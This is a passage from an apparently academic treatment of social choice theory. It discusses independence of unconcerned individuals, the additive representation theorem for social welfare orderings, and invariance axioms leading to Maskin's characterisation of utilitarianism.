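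Fleurbaey uses the removal version to derive strict Pareto from the weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when everybody gains. The list (4, 4, 11) differs from (4, 4, 10) only in C's utility. If we may remove A and B, a one-person society remains, with utility 11 in the first outcome and 10 in the second. The weaker condition ranks the first outcome higher, and this ranking must still hold when A and B return. The minimum rule satisfies the weaker condition but not strict Pareto, so it must violate the removal version.

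In economic models, Fleurbaey's removal version also uses a different definition of "unconcerned". A person is unconcerned if they receive the same bundle of goods in both outcomes, even if their utility changes. Someone whose utility falls because they envy a neighbour's new car still has the same bundle, so they are unconcerned by this definition but concerned by Moulin's. The rest of this section uses Moulin's definition, which depends only on utility.

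### Independence of people and independence of options

Independence of unconcerned individuals is about people, unlike the similarly named independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is about options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the founding result of social choice theory, relies on the latter.

Utilities can be arranged in a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each person. Binary independence, one of the three conditions behind welfarism, lets us cross out every row except the two we are comparing. Independence of unconcerned individuals lets us cross out every column in which those two rows have the same entry. When both conditions hold, only the concerned people's utilities in the two outcomes are left. d'Aspremont and Gevers draw the same parallel, because the decision-maker need not define the set of options precisely under the first condition, or the set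 of people under the second.

Arrow's own condition is stricter than binary independence because it also excludes utility numbers. As in majority voting, only each person's ranking of the two options counts. Fleurbaey therefore objects to using the same name for both conditions.

A rule can satisfy either kind of independence without the other. The rank-dependent sum uses no information about third options, but it uses C's level. The Borda count satisfies independence of unconcerned individuals but violates binary independence. Suppose A ranks three options x, y, z and B ranks them y, x, z. With one point for each option placed below, x and y tie at 3. If B moves z up to second place, x drops to 2 points and y still has 3, although neither person has changed their mind about x and y. A third voter who is indifferent between x and y places the same options below each of them, and so adds the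 same number of points to both and cannot affect how they compare, wherever that voter puts z.

### Whether C's level should matter

Independence follows if the zero point of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. We can then add 10 to all of C's numbers without changing anything real. This turns (1, 9, 0) and (4, 4, 0) into (1, 9, 10) and (4, 4, 10), so the ranking must stay the same. As d'Aspremont and Gevers observed, any invariance axiom that rules out comparisons of utility levels between people implies independence. But if levels are comparable, C is worse off than A and B at 0 and better off than both at 10, so we need a reason to ignore this difference.

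#### Who belongs to society

Moulin's main argument comes from small decisions. Suppose a town is choosing a site for a library, and a planner knows how well each site would suit the people who might use it. If the utilities of unaffected people can influence the choice, the planner also has to decide exactly which unaffected people to include, such as whether to count residents of the next town or people who never read. If their utilities can't influence the choice, the planner can draw up a generous list, because including extra unaffected people won't change the result.

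The argument has three premises:

1. There is often no principled way to fix the exact membership of society for a small decision.
2. A rule that uses the utilities of unaffected people requires such a list.
3. An acceptable rule must be usable without one.

The first premise is plausible for libraries. The rank-dependent sum illustrates the second, since its ranking of P and Q depends on whether C's level is above or below 8. The third premise is the weak one. Fleurbaey argues that social preferences should take account of all ethically relevant information, whether or not anyone can get it. He imagines a utilitarian planner who learns that only utility levels are available, not differences. She could apply the minimum rule with this information but not the sum, yet that gives her no reason to become an egalitarian. She should remain a utilitarian and accept that her principle will be difficult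 to apply. Similarly, a planner who believes that C's level matters should not give up that belief because C is hard to find.

Moulin's formal condition is also too weak for this argument. A planner who is unsure whether C belongs on the list doesn't know how many entries the list has, and the condition doesn't cover adding or deleting entries. The rule that adds for three people and multiplies for two satisfies the condition, but the choice would still depend on whether C belongs. The argument therefore supports the removal version, or at least using matching rules for societies of different sizes.

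Even the removal version only partly determines who belongs on the list. As d'Aspremont and Gevers note, the list must still include everyone with an interest in the outcome. If a new dam would flood farms across a border, the farmers are concerned, and independence does not determine whether a government may leave them out. The argument is strongest for people whom no decision can now affect, especially the dead.

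Moulin adds that violating independence conflicts with end-state justice, the view that we should judge outcomes by the utilities in them and not by how they came about. This seems to be a mistake, or at least to need another premise. The minimum rule and the rank-dependent sum use only the utilities in each outcome, and they violate independence because they use all of those utilities, including those of unconcerned individuals.

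#### Leaving decisions to those affected

Fleurbaey lists two political arguments for the axiom. One is that in a democratic contest between two options, people who are indifferent are unlikely to express a preference, so they don't influence the result. The other appeals to subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be under the control of the people they concern. Outsiders may advise those people but should not have the power to decide.

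Both arguments wrongly assume that using information about C gives C power over the choice. When the rank-dependent sum switches from Q to P because C has 10 instead of 0, the rule has only used a fact about C's life. C has not voted, vetoed anything or even expressed a wish. A and B could exclude C from a vote and still both think that C's situation is relevant to what they ought to do. The comparison with voting is also weak because voting rules ignore everybody's utility level, so an argument based on how votes work would exclude the levels of A and B as well as C's.

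The administrative argument for delegation is more convincing. Suppose A and B live in one district and C in another. Under independence, the office in A and B's district can rank P and Q from local data and reach the same ranking as the national government would from complete data. Under the rank-dependent sum, the office can't, because it doesn't know whether to weight A and B by 2 and 1 or by 3 and 2.

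The office could report its district's representative utility to the capital. Blackorby and colleagues define a group's representative utility as the level that, if everyone in the group had it, would be exactly as good as the group's actual utilities. Their population substitution principle, a related condition, requires that replacing a group's utilities with this level leave the outcome equally good for the whole society. For A and B in P, the representative utility is 5 under the sum, and (5, 5, 10) has the same total as (1, 9, 10). Under the product it is 3, and (3, 3, 10) has the same product as (1, 9, 10), which is 90. A rank-dependent sum with weights 2 and 1 gives the pair a score of 11, so their representative utility is about 3.67. If C has 10, using this level in the national formula gives about 28.3 instead of the correct 31. If C has 0, the score is 11 with or without the substitution.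 Whether the district's figure is right therefore depends on the utility of someone who lives elsewhere.

But this convenience may matter little in a large country. The office could work out the weights for its own residents from national statistics on how many people are at each utility level, without knowing every stranger's utility. A government that cares about relative position could publish these statistics and still delegate the decision.

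#### Economy of information

The simplest argument for separability is that separable rules need less data. d'Aspremont and Gevers present separability as one way to be parsimonious with information, and Fleurbaey mentions that it makes calculations over subpopulations easy.

On its own, this argument would also support dictatorship, which is even more economical because it requires only one person's utility in each outcome, and majority voting, which needs no utility numbers. Nobody thinks that these savings justify ignoring the losses of the people whose utilities the rules leave out. Economy is a good reason to drop information that we already consider irrelevant, but it can't show that the information is irrelevant. Fleurbaey similarly objects to the phrase "irrelevant alternatives" because everyone agrees that a ranking should disregard irrelevant information, and the dispute is about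 what counts as irrelevant. The word "unconcerned" can mislead in the same way, since C's lack of a stake in the choice between P and Q doesn't show that C's situation is irrelevant to which is better.

#### Claims

Ng (2000), in *From separability to unweighted sum*, calls the case for separability compelling and bases an argument for utilitarianism on it. The practical considerations above seem too weak to support that argument. A better argument for separability would show directly that C's level is morally irrelevant.

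Adler's idea of claims, used earlier to argue for anonymity, also suggests an argument for independence. Between outcomes P and Q, A and B have opposing claims, and C has none. If the better outcome is the one the claims favour on balance, only the claims of A and B matter.

To derive independence, we must also assume that the strength of a claim depends only on the claimant's own utilities in the two outcomes. The argument for anonymity did not need this premise, because the opposing claims there were equally strong whatever C had. Here the claims differ, and C's level could affect how they balance. An egalitarian can agree that C has no claim and still think A's claim is stronger when other people have 10 than when they have 0.

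Fleurbaey reports the objection that society might reasonably care more about equality within a group that is poor compared with everyone else than within one that is much richer. But violating independence is not enough to capture this concern. The rank-dependent sum with weights 3, 2 and 1 violates independence, yet it does the opposite in the running example. When A and B are poorer than C, it gives A one and a half times B's weight and chooses the unequal outcome P. When they are richer than C, it gives A twice B's weight and chooses Q.

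## Why the two axioms lead to a sum

Independence of unconcerned individuals contains no arithmetic. It only lets us cross people out of a comparison. Yet together with anonymity and some background conditions, it determines most of the formula for social welfare. Suppose that:

- there are at least three people;
- each person's utility can be any number in some interval, the same interval for everyone, and the ordering ranks every combination of such numbers;
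- the ordering is continuous and satisfies strict Pareto;
- the ordering satisfies anonymity and independence of unconcerned individuals.

Then there is a continuous, increasing function g such that u is at least as good as v exactly when

g(u1) + ... + g(un) ≥ g(v1) + ... + g(vn).

The function g is unique except for its unit and zero point, so the only functions that work as well as g are those of the form αg + β with α positive. The core of the theorem comes from *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 1983), a reprint of a 1960 paper. W. M. Gorman generalized it in 1968.

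The converse is easy to check. C's term g(c) appears in both totals and cancels, so such a sum satisfies independence. It satisfies anonymity because the order of the terms doesn't change the total. Strict Pareto holds because g is increasing, and continuity because g is continuous. Deriving g from the axioms is harder, since none of them involves such a function.

Additivity is a property of the ordering, so a formula can represent an additive ordering without looking like a sum. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives the example 1 + x + y + xy. This equals (1 + x)(1 + y), so it ranks pairs the same way as ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y). The product rule is also additive, because taking its logarithm gives a sum. The theorem therefore doesn't prove utilitarianism, which is the special case where g(u) = u.

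### Building g out of rankings

In the proof, we measure A's gains by the losses to C that they offset. For example, we can suppose that we know only how the product rule ranks vectors of positive utilities, not its formula. The symbol ~ means "is exactly as good as".

Choose two levels for C, r0 and a higher one, r1. C's drop from r1 to r0 will be the unit of measurement. Start A at a(0) = r0 and look for the level a(1) at which A's gain exactly offsets C's drop. Then do the same from a(1), and so on:

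(a(k+1), x, r0) ~ (a(k), x, r1), for k = 0, 1, 2, ...

Here x is B's level. Measurement theorists call this series of levels a standard sequence. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) use it in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* to explain the additive theorem for choices with several attributes.

Let r0 be 1 and r1 be 2. C's drop from 2 to 1 halves the product, so A's utility has to double to make up for it, and the ladder is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If we ranked by the sum, the same unit would give 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

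Each step exists because of continuity. With A still at a(k), the left-hand vector is worse, because C has less and nobody else has changed. Now raise A gradually. If the left-hand vector eventually becomes better, A must pass a level at which the two are equally good, since a continuous ordering can't jump from worse to better. Strict Pareto ensures that there is only one such level. (Leximin isn't continuous, and its ladder ends at a(1): no further gain for A makes up for C's drop.)

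Independence ensures that the steps don't depend on B, who has x in both vectors. If a tie holds with B at 3, it also holds with B at 300. Without the axiom, the ladder could differ for each x. For example, under the rank-dependent sum with weights 3, 2 and 1, again with r0 = 1 and r1 = 2, the first step takes A from 1 to 2. If B is at 0, the next step takes A to 4, because (4, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 2) both score 6. If B is at 10, it takes A only to 3.5, because (3.5, 10, 1) and (2, 10, 2) both score 20. The size of A's gains then depends on B's utility, so we can't record it in a function of A's utility alone.

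The ladder cannot have infinitely many steps all below some level in the interval. If it did, the steps would converge to a limit L, and continuity would give (L, x, r0) ~ (L, x, r1). This contradicts strict Pareto, which ranks the second vector higher. So the ladder climbs past every level in the interval, unless it first gets within one step of the top. The same construction runs downward from a(0), and for the product it gives 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

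### Trading steps between people

So far we have compared only A's gains with C's losses. By anonymity, B has the same ladder as A, so we can use C as a go-between:

(a(k+1), a(j), r0) ~ (a(k), a(j), r1) ~ (a(k), a(j+1), r0).

In the first tie, A goes down a step and C goes up from r0 to r1. In the second, C goes back down and B goes up a step.

| Tie | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| (a(k+1), a(j), r0) ~ (a(k), a(j), r1) | A's ladder, with independence allowing B to be at a(j) |
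| (a(k), a(j), r1) ~ (a(k), a(j+1), r0) | Anonymity, which gives B the same ladder, with independence allowing A to be at a(k) |
| (a(k+1), a(j), r0) ~ (a(k), a(j+1), r0) | Transitivity |
| (a(k+1), a(j), c) ~ (a(k), a(j+1), c) for every c | Independence, because C has r0 in both vectors above |

When social welfare is the product of utilities, k = 2 and j = 1 give (8, 2, 1) ~ (4, 2, 2) ~ (4, 4, 1), because all three products are 16. A's step from 4 to 8 counts as much as B's step from 2 to 4, although it is twice as large in units of utility.

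So one step up for A offsets one step down for B, wherever they are on the ladder, and we can define g(a(k)) = k to count steps. If two vectors on the ladder have the same total number of steps, we can turn one into the other by moving single steps between people, so they are equally good. If u has more steps than v, we can rearrange u's steps until everyone has at least as many as in v and someone has more, so u is better by strict Pareto. The ordering therefore ranks vectors on the ladder by the sum of g. In a larger society, everyone else stays at the same level during each trade.

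This settles the running example under the product rule. In Q = (4, 4, c), A and B have two steps each. In P = (1, 9, c), A has no steps and B is between the third step, 8, and the fourth, 16. If B had 16, P would also have four steps in total and would tie with Q. B has only 9, so P is worse, whatever C's level is.

A coarse ladder can't settle every comparison, though. In (3, 6, c), A has between one and two steps and B between two and three, so we know only that their total is between three and five. We need smaller steps to compare this vector with Q.

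Continuity supplies a level h between r0 and r1 such that (h, h, c) ~ (r0, r1, c). If we use the drop from h to r0 as the unit, two new steps make one old step, so g(h) = 1/2. For the product, h is the square root of 2, about 1.41, and the new ladder is 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83, 4, 5.66, 8. Three half-steps take A to 2.83 and five take B to 5.66, which makes four whole steps, the same total as Q. Both A and B have slightly more than that in (3, 6, c), so it is better than Q. Its product is 18c, and Q's is 16c.

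Repeating the halving gives quarter-steps, eighth-steps and so on. If a gap from p to a higher level q remained however many times we halved, then in the limit, as the unit shrank to zero, (q, x, r0) and (p, x, r0) would be equally good, which would contradict strict Pareto. Every utility level therefore has ladder levels as close to it as we like, and their step counts converge to the value of g there. For the product, g(u) is the base-2 logarithm of u, the number of doublings from 1 to u.

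We still have to rank vectors that aren't on any ladder. If u has a larger g-total than v, some ladder vector slightly below u has a larger total than some ladder vector slightly above v, so u is better. If the totals are equal, u and v must tie. If one were better, it could lose a little utility and, by continuity, still be better, although its total would now be smaller.

### The uniqueness of g

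Suppose that another function, f, also represents the ordering as a sum. Each tie on the ladder then gives

f(a(k+1)) − f(a(k)) = f(r1) − f(r0),

so f also rises by the same amount at every step. It rises by half that amount at every half-step, and so on. At the ladder levels, f can therefore differ from g only in its unit and zero point, and since both functions increase and g is continuous, the same is true between those levels.

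Bergstrom gives a short proof for smooth functions. If the sum of the f's and the sum of the g's represent the same ordering, the first is an increasing function F of the second. Differentiating with respect to A's utility gives f′(uA) = F′ · g′(uA). Differentiating again with respect to B's utility gives 0 = F″ · g′(uA) · g′(uB). Since g′ is positive, F″ is zero and F is a straight line.

The uniqueness applies only among sums, since many other formulas represent the same ordering. But if we write welfare as a sum, we can't stretch only one part of g. Switching from base 2 to natural logarithms, for example, multiplies every value of g by about 0.693, so the gain from 4 to 8 still counts as much as the gain from 1 to 2.

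The utilities are given from the start, and g represents how much weight the social ordering gives to gains at each level of utility. The theorem therefore does not identify the true scale of well-being. Two planners who agree about how well off A, B and C are can still have different functions g.

### One function for everyone

Without anonymity, the same method yields a sum, but each person may have a different function:

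gA(uA) + gB(uB) + gC(uC).

The weighted sum 2uA + uB + uC is a simple case. If the unit is C's drop from 2 to 1, and A and B both start at 1, then A's ladder is 1, 1.5, 2 and B's is 1, 2, 3. Stranger combinations also satisfy the remaining conditions, such as A's utility plus the logarithm of B's plus the square root of C's.

To see that anonymity removes the differences, give A the level x and B the level y, then swap them. The two vectors must be equally good, so

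gA(x) + gB(y) = gA(y) + gB(x).

Rearranging gives gA(x) − gB(x) = gA(y) − gB(y), so the two functions differ by a constant. This constant adds the same amount to every total, so we can drop it and use one function for both people. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, use the same argument for gambles, with equally likely events in place of people.

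The additive form comes from independence of unconcerned individuals and does not require anonymity. A social welfare function that favours one individual over others must still be additive if it satisfies the other conditions.

The sum does not require strict Pareto either, although the ladder relied on it throughout. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves that a continuous ordering satisfying independence has an additive representation if at least three of the coordinates affect the ranking. Without strict Pareto, the result also covers rules under which higher utility is sometimes worse. For example, a planner could add up the squared distance of each person's utility from 5 and prefer the smallest total. Strict Pareto rules these out by requiring g to be increasing.

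### What Debreu and Gorman each proved

Each coordinate in the theorem was originally an amount of some good, and economists wanted to know when a consumer's preferences over bundles come from adding up a separate value for each good. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Paul Samuelson and Wassily Leontief independently found the answer for three or more goods in the 1940s. Samuelson's condition was that the rate at which the consumer will trade one good for another doesn't depend on the amounts of the rest. Bergstrom applies this condition to a family. If someone cares about several relatives and has additive preferences, the rate at which they trade bananas for George against bananas for Hazel can't depend on how happy Isobel is.

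These early proofs used calculus, so they needed smooth functions. Fishburn and Wakker credit Debreu with the first proof that required only continuity. The coordinates in his proof don't have to be numbers, and they can differ in kind. Fleming, who derived a sum for social welfare in 1952, had used a grid like the one above, but with infinitely small steps.

Gorman reduced the number of groups for which we have to assume independence. If independence holds for two overlapping groups, such as {A, B} and {B, C}, his theorem extends it to the group of all three people. Fishburn and Wakker point out that assuming independence for every pair is enough to get the additive form.

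Every use of independence in the ladder concerned exactly two people, so the proof needs independence only for disputes between two people. Given the other premises, if independence holds for all such disputes, welfare is a sum, and independence then holds for disputes among any number of people. This rules out a natural compromise in the ethical debate, which is to accept independence for a dispute between two neighbours, where it seems absurd to ask about the rest of the country, but reject it for a tax reform that affects half the population.

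Another version of the axiom would let a change in C's level turn a strict preference into a tie, as it can under the minimum rule, but never reverse it. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which Gorman's theorem fails under this nonstrict separability. But given continuity and strict Pareto, this version is as strong as the original. Suppose p is better than q when C has 10, and the two tie when C has 0. If A gets slightly more in q, then q is better when C has 0, by strict Pareto. If the extra amount is small enough, p is still better when C has 10, by continuity. Changing C's level then reverses the ranking, which even this version forbids.

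### Why two people are not enough

In a society of two, strict Pareto already implies independence, so the axiom can't do any work there. The following rule satisfies all the other premises of the theorem but isn't additive:

W = 2 × (the lower utility) + (the higher utility).

A two-person welfare function that gives the worse-off person's welfare twice the weight of the better-off person's is continuous and anonymous, and it goes up whenever either person gains. But its ranking can't be represented by a sum g(x) + g(y) with g smooth and increasing. If the worse-off person is at x and the better-off person at y, a tiny gain for the first offsets a loss twice as large for the second, so g′(x) would have to equal 2g′(y) whenever x is below y. At levels 1, 2 and 3, the slope at 1 would then be twice the slope at 2, and the slope at 2 twice the slope at 3, which makes the slope at 1 four times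 the slope at 3. But the same condition requires the slope at 1 to be twice the slope at 3. Both can hold only if all three slopes are zero, and since the argument works for any three levels, g would be constant.

Whole numbers give the same result without assuming that g is smooth:

- (1, 6) ~ (2, 4), because both score 8.
- (2, 12) ~ (5, 6), because both score 16.

If the rule were a sum, these ties would mean g(1) + g(6) = g(2) + g(4) and g(2) + g(12) = g(5) + g(6). Adding the equations and cancelling g(2) and g(6) leaves g(1) + g(12) = g(5) + g(4). So (1, 12) and (5, 4) would have to tie, but they score 14 and 13.

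A's rise from 1 to 2 exactly offsets B's drop from 6 to 4, and A's rise from 2 to 5 exactly offsets B's drop from 12 to 6. With only two people, the axioms don't guarantee that A's whole rise, from 1 to 5, exactly offsets B's whole drop, from 12 to 4, though one would expect it to.

A third person does guarantee it. Suppose that the two ties hold in a society of three, whatever C has. Then:

1. (1, 6, 12) ~ (2, 4, 12), which is the first tie with C at 12.
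2. (2, 4, 12) ~ (2, 12, 4), by swapping B and C.
3. (2, 12, 4) ~ (5, 6, 4), which is the second tie with C at 4.

By transitivity, (1, 6, 12) ~ (5, 6, 4). By anonymity, we can swap B's and C's utilities in each vector, which gives (1, 12, 6) ~ (5, 4, 6). C now has 6 in both vectors, so by independence (1, 12, c) ~ (5, 4, c) for every c. The two-person rule does not rank (1, 12) and (5, 4) as tied, so no ordering of three people's utilities that satisfies anonymity and independence can treat A and B as that rule does.

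The missing property is called the Thomsen condition, after the geometer Gerhard Thomsen. Wakker shows that the additive theorem holds for two coordinates if we add this condition to the premises. Debreu's own proof uses the geometry behind the condition. With A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, we can draw three families of lines: the verticals, the horizontals and the curves that connect equally good points. If welfare is a sum, relabelling both axes in units of g turns the curves into parallel straight lines, as logarithmic graph paper does for the product rule. Such a relabelling is possible only if certain hexagons made of pieces of the three families close. Under the two-person rule above, every curve has a kink where A and B are equally well off, and hexagons that straddle the kink can fail to close.

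Some textbook statements omit the condition on the number of people. Moulin, for example, states that any continuous ordering that is independent of unconcerned agents has an additive representation, without requiring a minimum number of agents. The omission makes no difference for a society of any realistic size. But when applied to two people, such as a couple dividing their chores or two heirs, the statement wrongly implies that the kinked rule is a sum.

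### When utility comes in separate levels

The theorem also assumes that utility can take every value in an interval. Each step of the ladder relies on this assumption, because some level must exactly offset C's drop. If utility comes only in separate levels, there may be no such level.

Suppose there are three people and the only possible levels are 0, 4, 6 and 7. Rank vectors by their totals. Apart from rearrangements of the same numbers, only three pairs of lists have equal totals, and we can break these ties as follows:

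| Total | Ranked higher | Ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 14 | 4, 4, 6 | 0, 7, 7 |
| 18 | 4, 7, 7 | 6, 6, 6 |

The ordering is anonymous because it ranks rearrangements of a list equally. It satisfies strict Pareto because a list with a higher total always ranks higher. It also satisfies independence, because the two lists in each row have no number in common, so nobody is unconcerned when we compare them. In all other comparisons, an unconcerned person's utility adds the same amount to both totals. Continuity holds trivially because there are only finitely many vectors.

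Yet no function g can represent this ordering as a sum. The three lists in the middle column together contain one 0, three 4s, three 6s and two 7s, and so do the three lists in the right-hand column. The two columns must therefore have equal g-totals. But to represent the ordering, g would have to give each list in the middle column a higher total than the list next to it.

This example shows that continuity over an interval is a stronger assumption than it looks. Wakker calls such conditions technical because no observation can refute them on their own, but adds that they may have observable consequences in combination with others. Here they do, because if a planner's judgements about these lists match the table, no continuous ordering over a whole interval can contain those judgements and satisfy the two axioms and strict Pareto.

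Uniqueness can fail too. If the only levels are 0, 1 and 10, three people with 1 each have a smaller total than one person with 10 and two with 0. Replacing 10 with 20 therefore leaves every ranking the same, even though it changes more than the unit and zero point of g. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, describes the same effect for two coordinates that range from 0 to 1 and a third that takes only the values 0, 4 and 9. He also constructs an ordering in which two coordinates take every real value and the third takes only two values. This ordering satisfies independence but violates the Thomsen condition, because two points that should tie have the values 0.5 and about 0.501.

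How much this matters depends on what the separate levels represent. If a survey records well-being in whole numbers from 0 to 10 but well-being itself varies smoothly, the theorem applies to the ordering of well-being, which the survey measures coarsely. If people's lives can differ only by noticeable steps, a sum may still be the right rule, but it no longer follows from the axioms.

Finally, the ordering has to rank every combination of levels. With a fixed budget, most combinations are out of reach, and a planner might want to rank only the feasible ones. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, shows that the theorem can then fail, even if utilities vary smoothly. His domain consists of three joined boxes in three-dimensional space. In one part of it the first coordinate is low and the other two are high, and in another part the first is high and the other two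 are low. These two parts have no coordinate values in common, so independence never applies to a comparison between them. The ordering can then use a different scale in each part, and no single sum represents both. Wakker found that several published papers had wrongly assumed such domains cause no problems.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest avoiding the problem by treating the domain as everything the decision maker can imagine rather than everything that could happen. This seems reasonable for social welfare. We can judge that everyone having 100 would be better than everyone having 50, even if nobody knows how to bring about either.

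Vectors whose entries run in order of size are of particular interest for questions of inequality. Wakker proves that the additive theorem essentially holds on this restricted domain, except at the extremes of the scale. But we can't swap people's utilities without leaving the domain, so the functions need not be the same, and each position from worst-off to best-off can have its own. The rank-dependent sum with weights 3, 2 and 1 is an example.

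## How the measurement of utility fixes the shape of the sum

The axioms so far require one increasing function g for everyone, but they leave its shape open. The shape decides the running example. C's term cancels between P = (1, 9, c) and Q = (4, 4, c), so we only have to compare g(1) + g(9) with 2g(4):

| g(z) | A and B in P | A and B in Q | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 82 | 32 | P |
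| z | 10 | 8 | P |
| √z | 4 | 4 | tie |
| log z | 2.20 | 2.77 | Q |
| −1/z | −1.11 | −0.50 | Q |

Economists mostly narrow the choice with invariance axioms. Each requires the ranking to stay the same after a specified change in the utility scale, such as a new unit or a new zero.

### From a change of scale to an equation for g

Suppose the ranking must stay the same when we multiply everyone's utility by a positive number λ. Then adding up g(λz) for each person's utility z must rank vectors exactly as adding up g(z) does. As the last section showed, two functions can represent one ordering as sums only if they differ in nothing but unit and zero point. So for each λ there are numbers α and β, with α positive, such that

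g(λz) = αg(z) + β for every utility level z.

Adding a constant a to everyone's utility gives the same equation with z + a in place of λz. If we change only A's scale, B's and C's terms don't change, and since the sum uses the same unit for everybody, α must be 1.

| Change of scale | Equation | Possible g, up to unit and zero |
|---|---|---|
| Same new unit for everyone | g(λz) = αg(z) + β | z^p, log z, −z^(−q) |
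| Same shift for everyone | g(z + a) = αg(z) + β | e^(kz), z, −e^(−kz) |
| Both of these | g(λz + a) = αg(z) + β | z |
| A separate shift for each person | g(z + a) = g(z) + β | z |
| A separate unit for each person | g(λz) = g(z) + β | log z |

Here p, q and k are positive constants, and the rows that involve only units assume positive utilities.

### A common unit

Moulin motivates the first row with the example of money. If utilities are amounts people would pay, it should not matter whether we count in cents or in thousands of dollars. His utilities are positive, and zero usually represents the lowest feasible level.

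For a smooth g the equation is easy to solve. Differentiating with respect to z gives

λg′(λz) = αg′(z).

Dividing this equation at one level by the equation at another removes λ and α, so the relative weight of small gains at two levels depends only on the ratio of the levels. If we choose the unit of g so that g′(1) = 1, then g′(λz) = g′(λ)g′(z), and the only continuous solutions for g′ are powers of z. Integrating them gives the power family of z^p, log z and −z^(−q). Moulin notes that the result holds for every continuous, increasing g, smooth or not.

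The members differ in how much priority they give to people at low levels. With √z, a small gain for A at 1 counts three times as much as an equal gain for B at 9. With log z it counts nine times as much, and with −1/z it counts 81 times as much.

The three formulas form one continuous family. For small p, z^p is close to 1 + p log z, so ranking by z^p is almost the same as ranking by log z. At p = 0.01, the scores of A and B add up to 2.0222 in P and 2.0279 in Q. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 0.01 gives 2.22 and 2.79, close to the logarithmic scores in the table. As q grows, the rankings approach leximin.

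Not every member favours equality. For an additive welfare function, the Pigou-Dalton principle requires that when utility moves from a better-off to a worse-off person, g rises at least as much over the recipient's gain as it falls over the donor's loss. Bringing two people at x and y to their midpoint, for instance, gives

2g((x + y)/2) ≥ g(x) + g(y).

A continuous g that satisfies this for all x and y is concave, meaning its slope never increases. Conversely, if the slope never increases, no such transfer can lower the sum. The slope of z^p is pz^(p−1), which increases when p is above 1, so the principle excludes powers above 1, such as z². It allows z^p with p at most 1, log z, and −z^(−q) for every q.

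Someone who accepts all this can still choose either P or Q. They choose P if p is above 1/2, and Q if p is below 1/2 or if g is log z or any negative power. Pigou-Dalton does not decide between the two because moving from P to Q is not a pure transfer, since B loses 5 and A gains only 3.

The power family offers a range of attitudes to inequality only if nobody's utility can be negative. d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that ratios are hard to interpret when signs differ. A manager can compare two salespeople by the ratio of their sales, but the ratio of one branch's profit to another's loss means little. Allowing negative utilities rules out log z and the negative powers, because they fall without limit as z approaches zero from above. This leaves z^p above zero and −b|z|^p below it, with b positive. Concavity requires p to be at most 1 above zero and at least 1 below it, so p must equal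 1. The planner then has to count all gains above zero equally and all gains below zero equally, and can choose only how much more the latter count.

### A common zero

Adding 10 to the utilities of A and B changes the vectors to (11, 19, c) and (14, 14, c). Adding 10 to C's utility as well would not affect the rankings, because C's term cancels. The products for A and B are 209 and 196, so the product rule now ranks P higher instead of Q. Under √z, P and Q were tied, but P now scores higher, at about 7.68 against 7.48. Only the plain sum keeps its ranking for every pair of vectors and every shift.

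If we add t to both people's utilities, the products are (1 + t)(9 + t) for P and (4 + t)² for Q. They are equal at t = 3.5, and P has the larger product for every larger t, so a shift of 10 is more than enough to reverse the ranking. A planner who uses the product must therefore know, at least roughly, where zero is before comparing P with Q.

If adding the same constant to everyone's utility never changes a rule's ranking, the rule satisfies the second equation in the table. Differentiating that equation gives g′(z + a) = αg′(z), so the relative weight of two small gains depends on the difference between the utility levels instead of their ratio. If we set g′(0) = 1, then α = g′(a) and g′(z + a) = g′(z)g′(a), whose continuous solutions are exponentials. Integrating shows that g is e^(kz), z or −e^(−kz), with k > 0, up to a positive factor and an added constant. Pigou-Dalton excludes e^(kz)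 because it is convex, which leaves z, the plain sum, and −e^(−kz).

With −e^(−kz), the ranking of P and Q depends on k. At k = 0.1, the terms for A and B add up to about −1.31 in P and −1.34 in Q, so P is better. At k = 0.2, they add up to about −0.98 and −0.90, so Q is better. Adding 10 to everyone's utility multiplies every term by the same positive number, e^(−10k), so it never changes a ranking. But doubling everyone's utility has the same effect as doubling k. If a planner switches to a unit half the size and keeps k at 0.1, the choice changes from P to Q.

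The two families also reflect different views of inequality. Suppose everyone's life improves by 100 units, so that A rises from 1 to 101 and B from 9 to 109. With log z, a small gain for A counts nine times as much as an equal gain for B before the improvement, but only about 1.08 times as much afterward. With −e^(−0.2z), it counts about five times as much both before and after. Someone who cares about a gap of 8 because the person at the bottom is close to destitution will find the logarithm more plausible, while someone who objects to the gap itself may prefer the exponential.

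d'Aspremont and Gevers give both families in a more general form, with weights attached to positions from worst-off to best-off. The weights appear because their theorem assumes independence only for vectors whose entries run in order of size. Full independence, together with anonymity, makes the weights equal.

### Unit and zero together

The plain sum is the only member of both families, so it is the only additive rule whose ranking stays the same under common changes of both unit and zero. We can also see this from the slopes g′. Doubling the scale gives g′(1)/g′(2) = g′(2)/g′(4), and shifting down by 1 gives g′(2)/g′(4) = g′(1)/g′(3). So g′(2) = g′(3). Further shifts and changes of unit extend this equality to every pair of levels, so g is a straight line.

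Maskin proved this theorem in 1978 without assuming that g is smooth. He required the ranking of utility vectors to satisfy strict Pareto, anonymity, continuity, independence of unconcerned individuals, and invariance to a common change of unit and zero. With at least three people, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all five conditions. The first four conditions give the additive form, and invariance makes g linear.

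To show this last step, choose the unit and zero of g so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. By continuity there is a level m between 0 and 1 at which two people at m are exactly as good as one at 0 and one at 1, so g(m) = 1/2. Because the tie must survive a change of scale, the same fraction m works between any two levels b and a, with b the lower:

2g(b + m(a − b)) = g(a) + g(b).

Maskin applies this equation four times:

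| Lower level b | Higher level a | b + m(a − b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 2m − m² | g(2m − m²) = 3/4 |
| 0 | 2 − m | 2m − m² | g(2 − m) = 3/2 |
| 1 | 2 − m | 1 + m − m² | g(1 + m − m²) = 5/4 |
| 2m − m² | 1 + m − m² | 3m − 2m² | g(3m − 2m²) = 1 |

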